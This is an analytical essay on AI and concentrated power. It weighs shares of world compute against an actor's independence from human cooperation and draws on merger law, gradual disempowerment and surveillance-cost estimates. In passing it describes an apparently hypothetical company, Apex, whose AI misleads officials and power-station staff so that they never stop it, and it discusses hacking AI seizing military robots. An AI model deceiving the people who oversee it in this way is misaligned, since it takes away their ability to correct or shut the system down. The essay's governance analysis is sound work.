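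A share of 80% would give the two developers a lot of bargaining power. Their employees would have few comparable places to work, and a government that wanted to punish one developer could turn only to the other. They could also overwhelm smaller rivals in contests that depend on compute, such as finding weaknesses in software before someone else fixes them.

However, the projection counts compute that the developers use, and Epoch AI notes that the developers own very little of it. The cloud companies that own the machines could cut them off, though they would hesitate if two customers provided most of their income. They might be more willing if a government ordered them to.

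Like Alphabet, the two developers would still need TSMC for new chips, and no one could tell from their share if TSMC stopped supplying everyone. They would also need an enormous amount of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's had 1.4 by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the two previous years. If both companies' capacity tripled every year for five more years, their combined capacity would reach about 800 gigawatts. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. Power stations on that scale would need land, permits, fuel, grid connections and many thousands of builders and electricians, so the developers would depend on more people and more governments than they do now.

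Robots could eventually do some of this physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. That would matter only if the robots could do the job, and the ones in Ukraine still can't clear a building. The developers would also need human builders to put up the robot factories before robots could replace those builders.

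The remaining 16% of the world's compute would also be far larger than today's total. If the world started with 16 million H100e and the total tripled every year for five years, everyone other than the two developers would have about 610 million, or 38 times the original world total. A state of ten million people could easily rent the 54,000 H100e needed to monitor its cameras. An 80% share would therefore hardly limit what small governments could do to their own people, though it would limit what rivals could do against the two developers.

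### How far ahead the leaders are in 2026

Sceptics think no developer will get far enough ahead for any of this to happen, because others catch up too quickly. Most current evidence supports them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a 164. At a rate of 14 points a year, that gap amounts to less than two months of progress. The order also depended on the task, since GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. On the Artificial Analysis index, the two models tied at 53, and Meta's best model scored 48.

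Having the most compute has not guaranteed a place near the top. Google owns the most compute, yet in early September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among developers, behind the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Google released its Gemini 4 models later that autumn. No company has held the record for the largest data centre for long either. According to Epoch AI, the record has passed between sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others since August 2024.

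Open-weight models follow some months behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag in 2026 at four months. It also puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, which would be nearly seven months at the usual rate of progress, so the estimate depends a good deal on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives 3.4 months for the best open model in June 2026 and 9.8 months for the widest gap on record. Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions.

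The lag matters most in hacking, where an advantage could help someone seize power. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found in 2026 that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the same model, GLM-5.2, and judged it still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because a few months can make a large difference when abilities improve in jumps.

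All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Forethought points out that developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. If an open model is five months behind the best released model, and the leader has been using a better one for three months, the real gap is eight months. Outsiders can't tell whether that gap is growing.

Even eight months is short compared with the time needed to build a chip factory or a large power station. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than work that needs slow or expensive experiments. 80,000 Hours notes that a leader who suspected its AI might turn on it would have another reason to wait. If followers caught up within a year, the leader would have had little time to replace the people who make its chips, supply its power and repair its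 machines.

The leader might instead take over what others have already built. Forethought worries that someone with much better hacking AI could seize a military's robots rather than build an army, and that a break-in might take days rather than years. Apex also used what already existed, but more slowly. The government gave it a large part in running the country's AI, and the people who kept the chips and power stations working never had a reason to stop.

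## Several equal powers, each able to rule without its people

If no country or developer gets far ahead, the world may end up with several powers of about equal strength. None of them could overpower the rest, so the danger that share-based thresholds are best at detecting would be absent. The people inside each power could still be badly off.

### Five blocs with a fifth of the world's compute each

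Suppose that five blocs each have 1.6 billion people, a fifth of the world's population, and 20% of its compute. At the earlier estimate of 54,000 H100e for ten million people, watching every camera in a bloc would take about 8.6 million H100e. With the compute running at the end of 2025, each bloc would have only 3.2 million. But if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year and the world total grows 2.5-fold, every bloc has enough within a year:

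| | Share of each bloc | Compute of each bloc (H100e) | Compute needed to watch its own people (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 3.2 million | 8.6 million |
| After one year | 20% | 8 million | 2.9 million |
| After two years | 20% | 20 million | 1 million |

Shares stayed the same over these two years, so tracking them alone would miss that five governments had gained the means to watch their whole populations. If the blocs go on to automate their police, armies and most of their production, their shares could still be equal, but all five governments would need their people much less.

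Power among actors is relative, so if all five blocs double their drones, none is better placed to conquer another. A government's power over its own people is not relative in this way. If all five double their police drones, all five populations become easier to control. Compute share and capability share describe an actor's power among other actors, whereas independence describes its power over the people it rules.

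Amodei raises this possibility in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in reply to people who expect defences to keep up with AI weapons. He thinks only a country with comparably powerful AI could defend itself, so safety from conquest depends on a balance of power. He warns that even with such a balance, the world could split into "autocratic spheres", as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three superstates are too evenly matched to conquer one another. Each power could repress its own people, who would find it very difficult to overthrow their rulers without powerful AI of their own.

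### How automation loosens a government's ties to its people

Amodei has in mind rulers who want to repress people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments could stop serving their people without anyone planning it. In its account, people influence a government openly by voting, and less visibly because the government needs them to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

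| What people provide | How it has constrained governments | What automation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A government that lives on its people's earnings gains from educating them and letting them prosper | AI profits provide much of the revenue |
| Labour | Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the rules | Software drafts, interprets and applies the rules |
| Security forces | Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and governments avoid harming the groups they come from | Machines predict unrest and use force |

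Even autocracies have needed their people. Kulveit and colleagues give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn them into democracies two generations later. A bloc whose economy ran on AI might become rich without investing in either.

Each step towards automation can look sensible by itself. A tax office buys software because it costs less than clerks, and ministers ask AI for advice because the advice is good. Citizens may get less crime, less corruption and better services, and vote for more automation. Elections continue, but protests have less effect, and a government that later wants to take away a freedom loses little tax revenue or labour by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could go further than dictatorship and leave institutions that serve no human, including the people nominally in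 charge.

One possible remedy is to tax AI and share out the money. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI's economic risks, proposes a tax on tokens and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution in general would make people who used to support the state through their taxes depend on its payments, which would give the state leverage over them. A token tax could therefore provide for everyone but also, like oil revenue, free the government from relying on its citizens' taxes. Passing it early would help mainly if later governments found it hard to stop the payments.

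### Why competition between equals may speed this up

A country that keeps people working in its army, economy and regulatory bodies may fall behind countries that hand this work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. They quote MacInnes and co-authors, who studied how competition shapes states and concluded that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

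Suppose four of five equal blocs grow by 15% a year, while the fifth requires human approval for important decisions and grows by 10%. At these invented rates, the fifth bloc's share of their combined output falls from 20% to 14% after ten years and 9% after twenty. Its government would be under pressure to drop the requirement long before then, even if most voters supported it.

Some historical evidence suggests that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found this pattern in data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, from nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. They argue that new technology harms established groups, which press their governments to block it, and that leaders are more willing to override these groups when they fear foreign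 rivals.

With AI, the groups that stand to lose include the soldiers and officials whose ability to refuse orders protects everyone else. Five equal blocs might therefore replace these soldiers and officials sooner than a single dominant power would. However, the study does not cover AI, and rulers with railways and tractors still need soldiers. Rivalry between states has often helped ordinary people, because governments that needed motivated armies and skilled workers had reason to offer schooling and political rights. Once machines fight and work better than people, the same rivalry gives governments a reason to spend the money on machines instead.

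### Votes, capital and AI for citizens

One reply is that voters would keep legal control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal form for AI agents called the A-corp. It considers the objection that A-corps might come to own much of the economy, and answers that the remedies are political, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

A bloc that starts as a democracy has an advantage, because its voters can restrict the government before it automates its forces. But an election removes a government only if someone counts the votes honestly and someone makes the losers leave. If machines do both, the result depends on whom the machines obey. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests requiring autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. In a bloc with independent courts, judges could then block some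 of the orders that soldiers can refuse now.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that people could lose their wages and still own the economy. The income from AI would go to the owners of capital, who could have AI invest it for them. If AIs earned money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. Davidson accepts that most of the income from capital would go to the small fraction of people who own much of it. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts and a basic income as ways to spread the income more widely.

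Owners can also lose their position when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Good AI advisers might help today's owners avoid losing power that way, but could not protect them from a government that decided to confiscate their property and no longer needed their work or their sons as soldiers.

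Capital also gives most people an income without a veto. A million small shareholders in an AI company can't stop production the way a million striking workers can, because if they sell their shares, the price falls, someone else buys them and the data centres keep running.

Davidson further suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues propose similar "AI delegates". Compute would hardly be an obstacle. If a bloc's citizens controlled a tenth of its 20 million H100e, they would have one H100e for every 800 people. With a fairly small model, that is enough for each person's AI to read about 3 million tokens a day, or more than two million words. The AI could explain new laws, notice broken promises and help people organise a joint refusal. But the government could seize the machines or cut their power, and the AI's advice would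 not stop armed robots. Personal AI would probably protect people best while the government still needed votes or human police officers.

Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues most strongly about whether the most powerful people would lose control. If AI reliably does what its developers want, he sees no convincing reason why a head of state would, since truthful AI advisers could warn of the danger in time. He guesses that all humans losing power in this way is ten times less likely than either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. The disagreement matters much less to a ruler's subjects than to the ruler, because in both accounts the government no longer needs its subjects.

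Davidson also expects leaders to agree on limits, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. That seems less likely with more powers, since five blocs have ten relationships to manage instead of the one between two blocs. Davidson imagines several blocs and about 20 frontier companies when he tries to make the best case for the opposing view. Even if five rulers reached an agreement, they might promise not to attack one another's AI systems and leave each free to do as he liked at home.

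### Strong AI in the hands of small groups

Capability could spread well beyond governments. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep strong hacking AI away from malicious people. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models lagged by six to seven months in this field as of October 2026.

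As more people get strong models, capability shares become more equal and a damaging attack takes fewer people. Suppose an attack used to take 30 specialists, each with a 5% chance of warning the police. The chance that none of them would was 21%. If AI does most of the work and three people are enough, that chance rises to 86%. The group no longer needs the specialists, much as a ruler with robots no longer needs soldiers, and in both cases the public loses people who might have refused or given a warning.

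Amodei expects AI to keep making destruction easier. He worries most about biological attacks, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for large numbers of people. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where good investment might let defenders keep up.

A group that can shut down a power grid still can't run a country. Dissidents might use the same skills to disable police drones and regain some of their ability to obstruct the government. But the government could use far more compute to find and repair the drones' weaknesses first. Attacks on hospitals or power stations would also give it a reason to watch everyone more closely, with public support.

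### What a balance between powers protects

Equality between blocs protects each of them against conquest. An attacker with 20% of the world's compute might face the other 80%, whereas one with 60% could outmatch everyone else combined. This protection also matters to people living under a repressive government, because a single world dictatorship would leave nobody outside it to help them.

Outsiders can do a good deal without invading. Amodei wants democracies to equip their intelligence services with AI to disrupt and weaken autocracies from within. A free bloc could also send dissidents models, secure ways to communicate and information about how the police systems work. It could not easily send an army, because the balance of power that protects each bloc from aggressors also protects its government from anyone who wants to free its people by force.

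Some people could leave if another bloc would take them. East Germany built the Berlin Wall largely because it was losing so many workers. An automated bloc would lose little when people left, so its rulers might let them go more readily but would have less reason to keep them by treating them well. The receiving bloc would not need their labour either, so it would have to admit them for their own sake.

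Suppose the world is divided into five blocs, each with an independent 70% chance of becoming an autocracy that no longer needs its people. The chance that all five become such autocracies is 17%, compared with 70% for a single world government with the same odds. But the expected number of people living under such a government is 5.6 billion out of 8 billion in both cases. Dividing the world into blocs makes it much more likely that some people stay free, but it reduces the expected number of oppressed people only if the free blocs help people in the autocracies or take them in. If rivalry pushes all five blocs in the same direction, the outcomes are not independent and 17% is too low.

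## Whether independence should supplement share-based thresholds or replace them

Each of the five blocs could hold a fifth of the world's compute and stay under a 30% limit, even if its government no longer needed its people's cooperation. Share limits are common in competition law, and two recent AI laws set limits on computing power, but lawmakers designed all of them to address other dangers.

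### The thresholds in force in late 2026

| Rule | Threshold | What lawmakers wanted to catch |
|---|---|---|
| US merger guidelines | An HHI above 1,800 after the merger, or a merged share above 30%, and in either case a rise in the HHI of more than 100 | Mergers that weaken competition |
| EU law on dominant companies | A share of 50% or more is strong evidence of dominance; below 40%, dominance is unlikely | Companies that use a strong position to shut out rivals |
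| EU gatekeeper test (Digital Markets Act) | €7.5 billion of yearly turnover in the EU or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users there | Platforms that other businesses can hardly avoid |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations to train a model | General-purpose models that could do harm on a large scale |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with extra duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Models that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills more than 50 people |

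The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If compute were a market, five blocs with 20% each would score 5 × 20² = 2,000, which is above the limit in the American merger guidelines. But the guidelines apply only to mergers. The authorities presume a deal unlawful if a company with 29% of a market buys one with 2%, which raises the index by 116, but the guidelines don't cover the same company reaching 31% by buying more chips.

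Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) traces the 30% figure to the 1963 Supreme Court decision *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The 2023 guidelines still shape American merger review, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*.

The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026 for deals that companies notify after 1 January 2027 (Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni*, 2026). The April draft called a market share below 10% "low" and one of 50% or more "very high" (Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, 2026). It also treated a merger between competitors as unlikely to do harm if their combined share was below 25% (Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU*). Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'*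 (2026) reports that Germany and France had pushed for changes. Governments that want their companies to become global champions may be reluctant to set a low limit on compute.

EU law on dominant companies comes closest to a test of independence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) define dominance as economic strength that lets a company act largely "independently of its competitors, of its customers and ultimately of consumers". Market share is only evidence of dominance. The Commission can find a company dominant with a share below 40% if customers depend on it or its competitors lack capacity. Dominance is legal, but a dominant company must not abuse its position.

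However, independence has a narrow meaning in this definition. A company is independent if it can raise prices or let quality slip without losing much business, whether or not it could do without its engineers, its power suppliers or the courts.

The two AI laws count the operations used to train a model, regardless of the developer's share of the world's compute. Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute as an indicator of an AI system's risk. But a government that runs a downloaded model does no training, and neither law counts the operations used to run a model. The 54,000 H100e that would process the camera footage of a country of ten million could perform about 10²⁷ operations a year, if 30% of their peak speed were usable. That is ten times the Californian threshold and a hundred times the European one. The AI Act also exempts military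 and national-security uses.

New proposals have a similar gap. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not concentration of power, though he proposes separate limits on governments.

### Proposals to limit a share of the world's compute

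No published proposal appears to set a maximum percentage of the world's compute for one country or company. The closest is a limit on company ownership suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagines a company, AGI Corp, that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. He suggests that foreign governments and their citizens could buy its shares up to a high limit, such as 20% for any one country. This would limit how much of the company a country could own, but not how many chips.

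Other proposals limit absolute amounts. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that can connect only to an approved list of other chips, or that stop after a licensed amount of work. Limits like these apply to everyone equally. *A few comments on the proposed treaty* criticizes one treaty draft but defends its equal limits, on the grounds that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, so it doesn't matter who builds it. This argument doesn't extend to concentrated power, because that risk depends heavily on who builds AGI.

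*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* aims to prevent tyrannical concentration. Under its proposal, an international body and individual states would monitor the world's compute and stop anyone from building AI above capability thresholds that they agree on and adjust over time.

Politics may explain the lack of a percentage. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so any limit per country below that share would in effect be a demand on the US government. A limit of 20% per company would be a demand on Google, at least if compute is counted by who owns the chips.

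### Four rules and eight cases

Suppose a regulator wants to flag dangerous actors and can choose between four rules:

- **Share alone:** flag an actor whose share is above 30%.
- **Independence alone:** flag an actor that could go on controlling other people even if those people, and the staff it recruits from among them, refused to cooperate.
- **Either:** flag an actor that meets at least one of these tests.
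- **Both:** flag an actor only if it meets both.

The words "controlling other people" are essential. A farm that grows its own food, makes its own electricity and buys nothing could carry on for years if everyone else refused to deal with it. It is more independent than Alphabet or the US government, but it's harmless because its independence gives the farmer no power over anyone. If the farm also had the only well in the valley, the farmer would have power over the neighbors.

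Telling misses from false alarms also requires a separate standard of danger. Here an actor counts as dangerous if it could punish or control large numbers of people who have no practical way to stop it. "Share" means share of the world's compute, except for Bahrain (share of world GDP) and Anthropic (share of the large language models on the Department of War's classified systems).

| Case | Share | Independent? | Dangerous? | Share alone | Independence alone | Either | Both |
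|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of ten million that reads every camera | 0.34% | No, it needs police | Yes, while the police obey | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| State of five million with automated police | Under 1% | Yes | Yes | Miss | Caught | Caught | Miss |
| Bahrain in 2011 | 0.04% | Yes, of most citizens | Yes | Miss | Caught | Caught | Miss |
| Alphabet | 25% | No | No | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
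| OpenAI in November 2023 | Probably well under 30% | No | No | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Anthropic in early 2026 | 100% | No | No | False alarm | Cleared | False alarm | Cleared |
| Apex after its merger | About 43% | No | Yes | Caught | Miss | Caught | Miss |
| One of five equal blocs | 20% | Yes | Yes | Miss | Caught | Caught | Miss |

Apex's figure assumes that its 60% of the compute behind American AI is 60% of the 72% located in the United States. Using share alone misses four of the five dangerous actors and raises a false alarm about Anthropic. Using independence alone misses two and raises no false alarms. The "either" rule misses only one but still raises the false alarm about Anthropic. Requiring both catches none of the five, because it would flag only an actor that had outgrown its rivals and no longer needed its people, and by then a regulator could probably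 do little.

The eight cases are a selection and several are invented, so these counts are not success rates. They also depend on how danger is defined. If it meant the ability to overpower other countries, only Apex would qualify. Share alone would then flag Apex, while independence alone would miss it and wrongly flag the automated state, Bahrain and the blocs. Much of the disagreement about the two measures is therefore about whether to protect an actor's rivals or its subjects.

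Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. A share-based rule set at 20% would catch the blocs but also flag Alphabet. To catch the state that reads every camera, the threshold would have to be about 0.3%, or 48,000 of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Up to 333 actors could hold that much at once, and most of them would probably be harmless.

### The case for replacing share

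People who want to replace share-based thresholds can argue that repression has rarely required a large share of the world's resources. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company as much as 1%, yet almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. None of their governments would exceed a 30% limit on share of the world economy.

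Even in ordinary markets, regulators accept that market share can fail to reflect a company's power. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* explains that a company with no market share can still be an important competitor because of its research or access to data. The European Commission adds that high shares may not last in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, a description that fits AI fairly well.

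Dependence may also affect what powerful people want. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* argues that people with similar amounts of power, who depend on and influence one another, push each other towards the common good. Someone who no longer needs anybody is free of that pressure. If the argument is right, independence could worsen an actor's aims as well as make the actor harder to stop, though the essay doesn't measure this effect.

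Remedies for a large share can make things worse for a government's subjects. Breaking up a large AI supplier lowers every share, but it gives a government more companies to turn to when one refuses, much as the Department of War turned to Anthropic's rivals in 2026.

This position is weakest in the case of Apex, which gained control while thousands of people could still have stopped it. A regulator that looked only at independence would have had no reason to examine the merger.

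### The case for keeping share

Compute is easier to measure than independence from human cooperation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and Belfield, 2024) argues that compute suits regulation because governments can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because very few companies produce it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A regulator with access to TSMC's delivery records could track most new compute from the factory.

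Early warning is valuable because some changes are hard to reverse. American companies must report planned mergers above a certain size and wait before completing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) explains that this lets the authorities act while the companies are still separate and avoid the complications of unwinding a merger.

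Independence from human cooperation, by contrast, may become visible only when people refuse to cooperate. Sheikh Hasina's dependence on the army became plain in her last two days in power. In an automated state, people would discover the government's independence when the police walked out and nothing changed. Forethought warns that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, so a measure that is clear only after that point would be of little use.

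But independence also leaves earlier signs. Suppose the state of five million starts with 20,000 police officers, buys 200 armed machines a year, and does not replace the 10% of officers who leave each year. After five years it has 1,000 machines and about 11,800 officers, fewer than the 12,000 it once needed to keep order. Anyone tracking both numbers each year would have several years' warning.

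Rules can also limit independence before a crisis. Forethought recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy such systems from several suppliers. Auditors could check compliance with both recommendations by examining contracts and command rights, without waiting for anyone to refuse an order.

### Ninety days without a group's help

A regulator could assess an actor's independence by asking which of its functions would stop if a given group refused to cooperate for 90 days. The regulator would assume that the actor can use its reserves, hire replacements and assign the work to AI it already has, but not that the group will give in.

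Here is a rough answer for Alphabet, using its figures for the third quarter of 2026 and Epoch AI's estimates of its compute:

| Group that refuses for 90 days | What stops | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Search advertisers | Probably much of the construction of data centres | About $63 billion of revenue |
| Cloud customers | Probably some construction | About $31 billion of revenue |
| AI researchers | Most work on new models | Perhaps 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, if rivals keep their pace |
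| Engineers who repair failures | A growing number of services, after some days | Users and advertisers who leave |
| TSMC | Deliveries of new AI chips | Compute share falls from 25% to about 19% |
| Power companies | Data centres, once backup fuel runs out | Nearly all revenue |
| The US government | Whatever it orders to stop and can enforce | Depends on the order |

The TSMC row assumes that deliveries stop immediately and that the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. The other entries are judgements, and Alphabet's own staff could make much better ones.

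Engineers, power companies and the government could each stop a large part of Alphabet within 90 days, so it clearly fails the test of independence. But the damage depends on the period, since losing the engineers for five days might have little effect and TSMC's refusal would do far more damage over two years. Recording how many days Alphabet could last without each group would therefore be more informative than giving it a pass or a fail.

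Repeating the exercise each year would show the trend. If AI agents took over repairs and Alphabet built its own power stations, engineers and power companies would drop off the list of groups that could stop it, even if its compute share stayed at 25%. Real strikes and power cuts would give better evidence than a questionnaire, because companies may not know what they depend on until it fails.

The exercise measures whether people could stop an actor, but gives little evidence of whether they would. Apex would fail it as clearly as Alphabet does, because officials and power-station staff could still shut Apex down. They don't because Apex's AI has misled them. A regulator would also have to find out who informs and advises the people with the power to refuse.

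### Gaming and concealment

Actors can manipulate both measures. A company with 36% of the world's compute could divide it among three subsidiaries with 12% each. SB 53 addresses a similar tactic by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's. A company could also rent chips if the law counts only the chips a company owns, or stop a training run just short of 10²⁶ operations.

A company could also argue for a wider market, since a large share of AI chips is a smaller share of all computer chips. The European Commission warns of a related mistake, the "cellophane fallacy". When a company already charges too much, its customers may seem willing to switch to poor substitutes that they would not consider at a fair price. A regulator that counts those substitutes overestimates the size of the market and underestimates the company's share. The Commission chooses whichever measure of share best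 reflects market power in each case, which is harder to game than a fixed formula but also harder for companies to predict.

An actor that wants to look dependent on people can keep them in jobs that no longer matter. Sania and colleagues found that the people who are supposed to check surveillance software often don't do so effectively. Counting such people would make a system look more dependent than it is. An inspector would have to find out whether the system stops when one of them refuses.

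A ruler might instead exaggerate his independence so that his police think refusing is pointless. He could also hide spare parts or machines. Amodei, drawing on Anthropic's own safety rules, says that when a list of requirements is fixed, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort. A fixed list of functions to audit could have the same problem.

The United Nations paper says that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight, and lists whistleblower protection among the ways to check developers' claims. But the number of possible whistleblowers falls as independence grows. If each person who operates armed machines had a 1% chance of reporting an abuse, at least one report would be almost certain with 4,200 operators, but the chance would be only 34% with 42.

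Even if independence matters more, there is good reason to keep measuring compute share, which becomes easier to detect as it grows because millions of chips need gigawatts of electricity. Independence becomes harder to detect as it grows, because fewer people know about it.

### Share to start an inquiry, independence to judge the result

A large share could start an inquiry, and the actor's independence could then determine how serious the finding is. Several existing laws work similarly. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing one.

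With a share threshold of 20%, a regulator would examine Alphabet, find several groups that could stop it within weeks, and perhaps ask only for a yearly report. If those groups disappeared one by one, the regulator could require Alphabet to remain partly dependent on others, or block purchases that would further reduce that dependence.

This arrangement would never cover the state of five million, whose share is too small to start an inquiry. It needs a second trigger that applies at any size, such as a plan to automate surveillance, arrests or the use of force. That trigger would also cover the state that reads every camera, which all four rules missed. The drawback would be more inquiries, many of them into harmless projects such as traffic cameras.

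Someone must also be able to conduct the inquiry. A competition authority can examine a company, and courts or a parliament can examine their own government if they are independent enough, but nobody can make a foreign autocrat answer questions about his police. Before selling him machines and spare parts, exporters could still estimate how long he would stay in power without his officers, but so far they have shown little interest in using their leverage this way.

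### Legitimacy as an alternative

One can also object that neither measure matters much, and that what matters is how an actor gained its power and who can hold it to account. Tyrants have ruled with millions of willing helpers, and OpenAI's staff used the company's dependence on them to overrule the board that was supposed to oversee it. A company may gain a large share by making better products, and an elected government may automate its tax office to everyone's benefit.

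Askell and colleagues offer three questions for judging this: whether the actor gained power by methods widely recognised as fair or by fraud and coercion, whether elections, courts or a free press still constrain it, and whether it acts openly. These questions work well for the cases that independence misses. Apex conceals what its AI is doing, and a state that uses cameras to hunt its critics probably answers to no independent court. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly and went to court over them, so it does much better on these questions than it would if judged by its 100% share.

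But people who disagree about politics often disagree about legitimacy too. In their arguments about legitimacy, Hegseth argued that elected leaders should decide what the armed forces do, while Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The two sides could still work out together how many technicians would be able to stop a drone force.

Machines can also outlast a government's legitimacy. Suppose an elected government automates its police, and each of the next five elections has a 10% chance of bringing in a government that would ignore the courts. The chance that at least one of them does so is 41%, and that government would inherit the machines regardless of its predecessor's good intentions.

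Accountability also depends partly on independence. A court that rules against a government needs people to carry out the ruling. If the only force in the country is automated and obeys the head of state, the court can no longer stop him. Askell and colleagues also ask how reversible a harm would be, which depends largely on whether anyone can still refuse orders.

They accept that legitimate governments may need to develop dangerously powerful capabilities for defence, so a rule against all independence would go too far. Amodei would allow fully autonomous weapons against foreign attackers but ban their use at home, including by the police. Under such a ban, a government that wanted to use force against its own people would still have to find people willing to do it, even though the country's share of the world's compute would not change.
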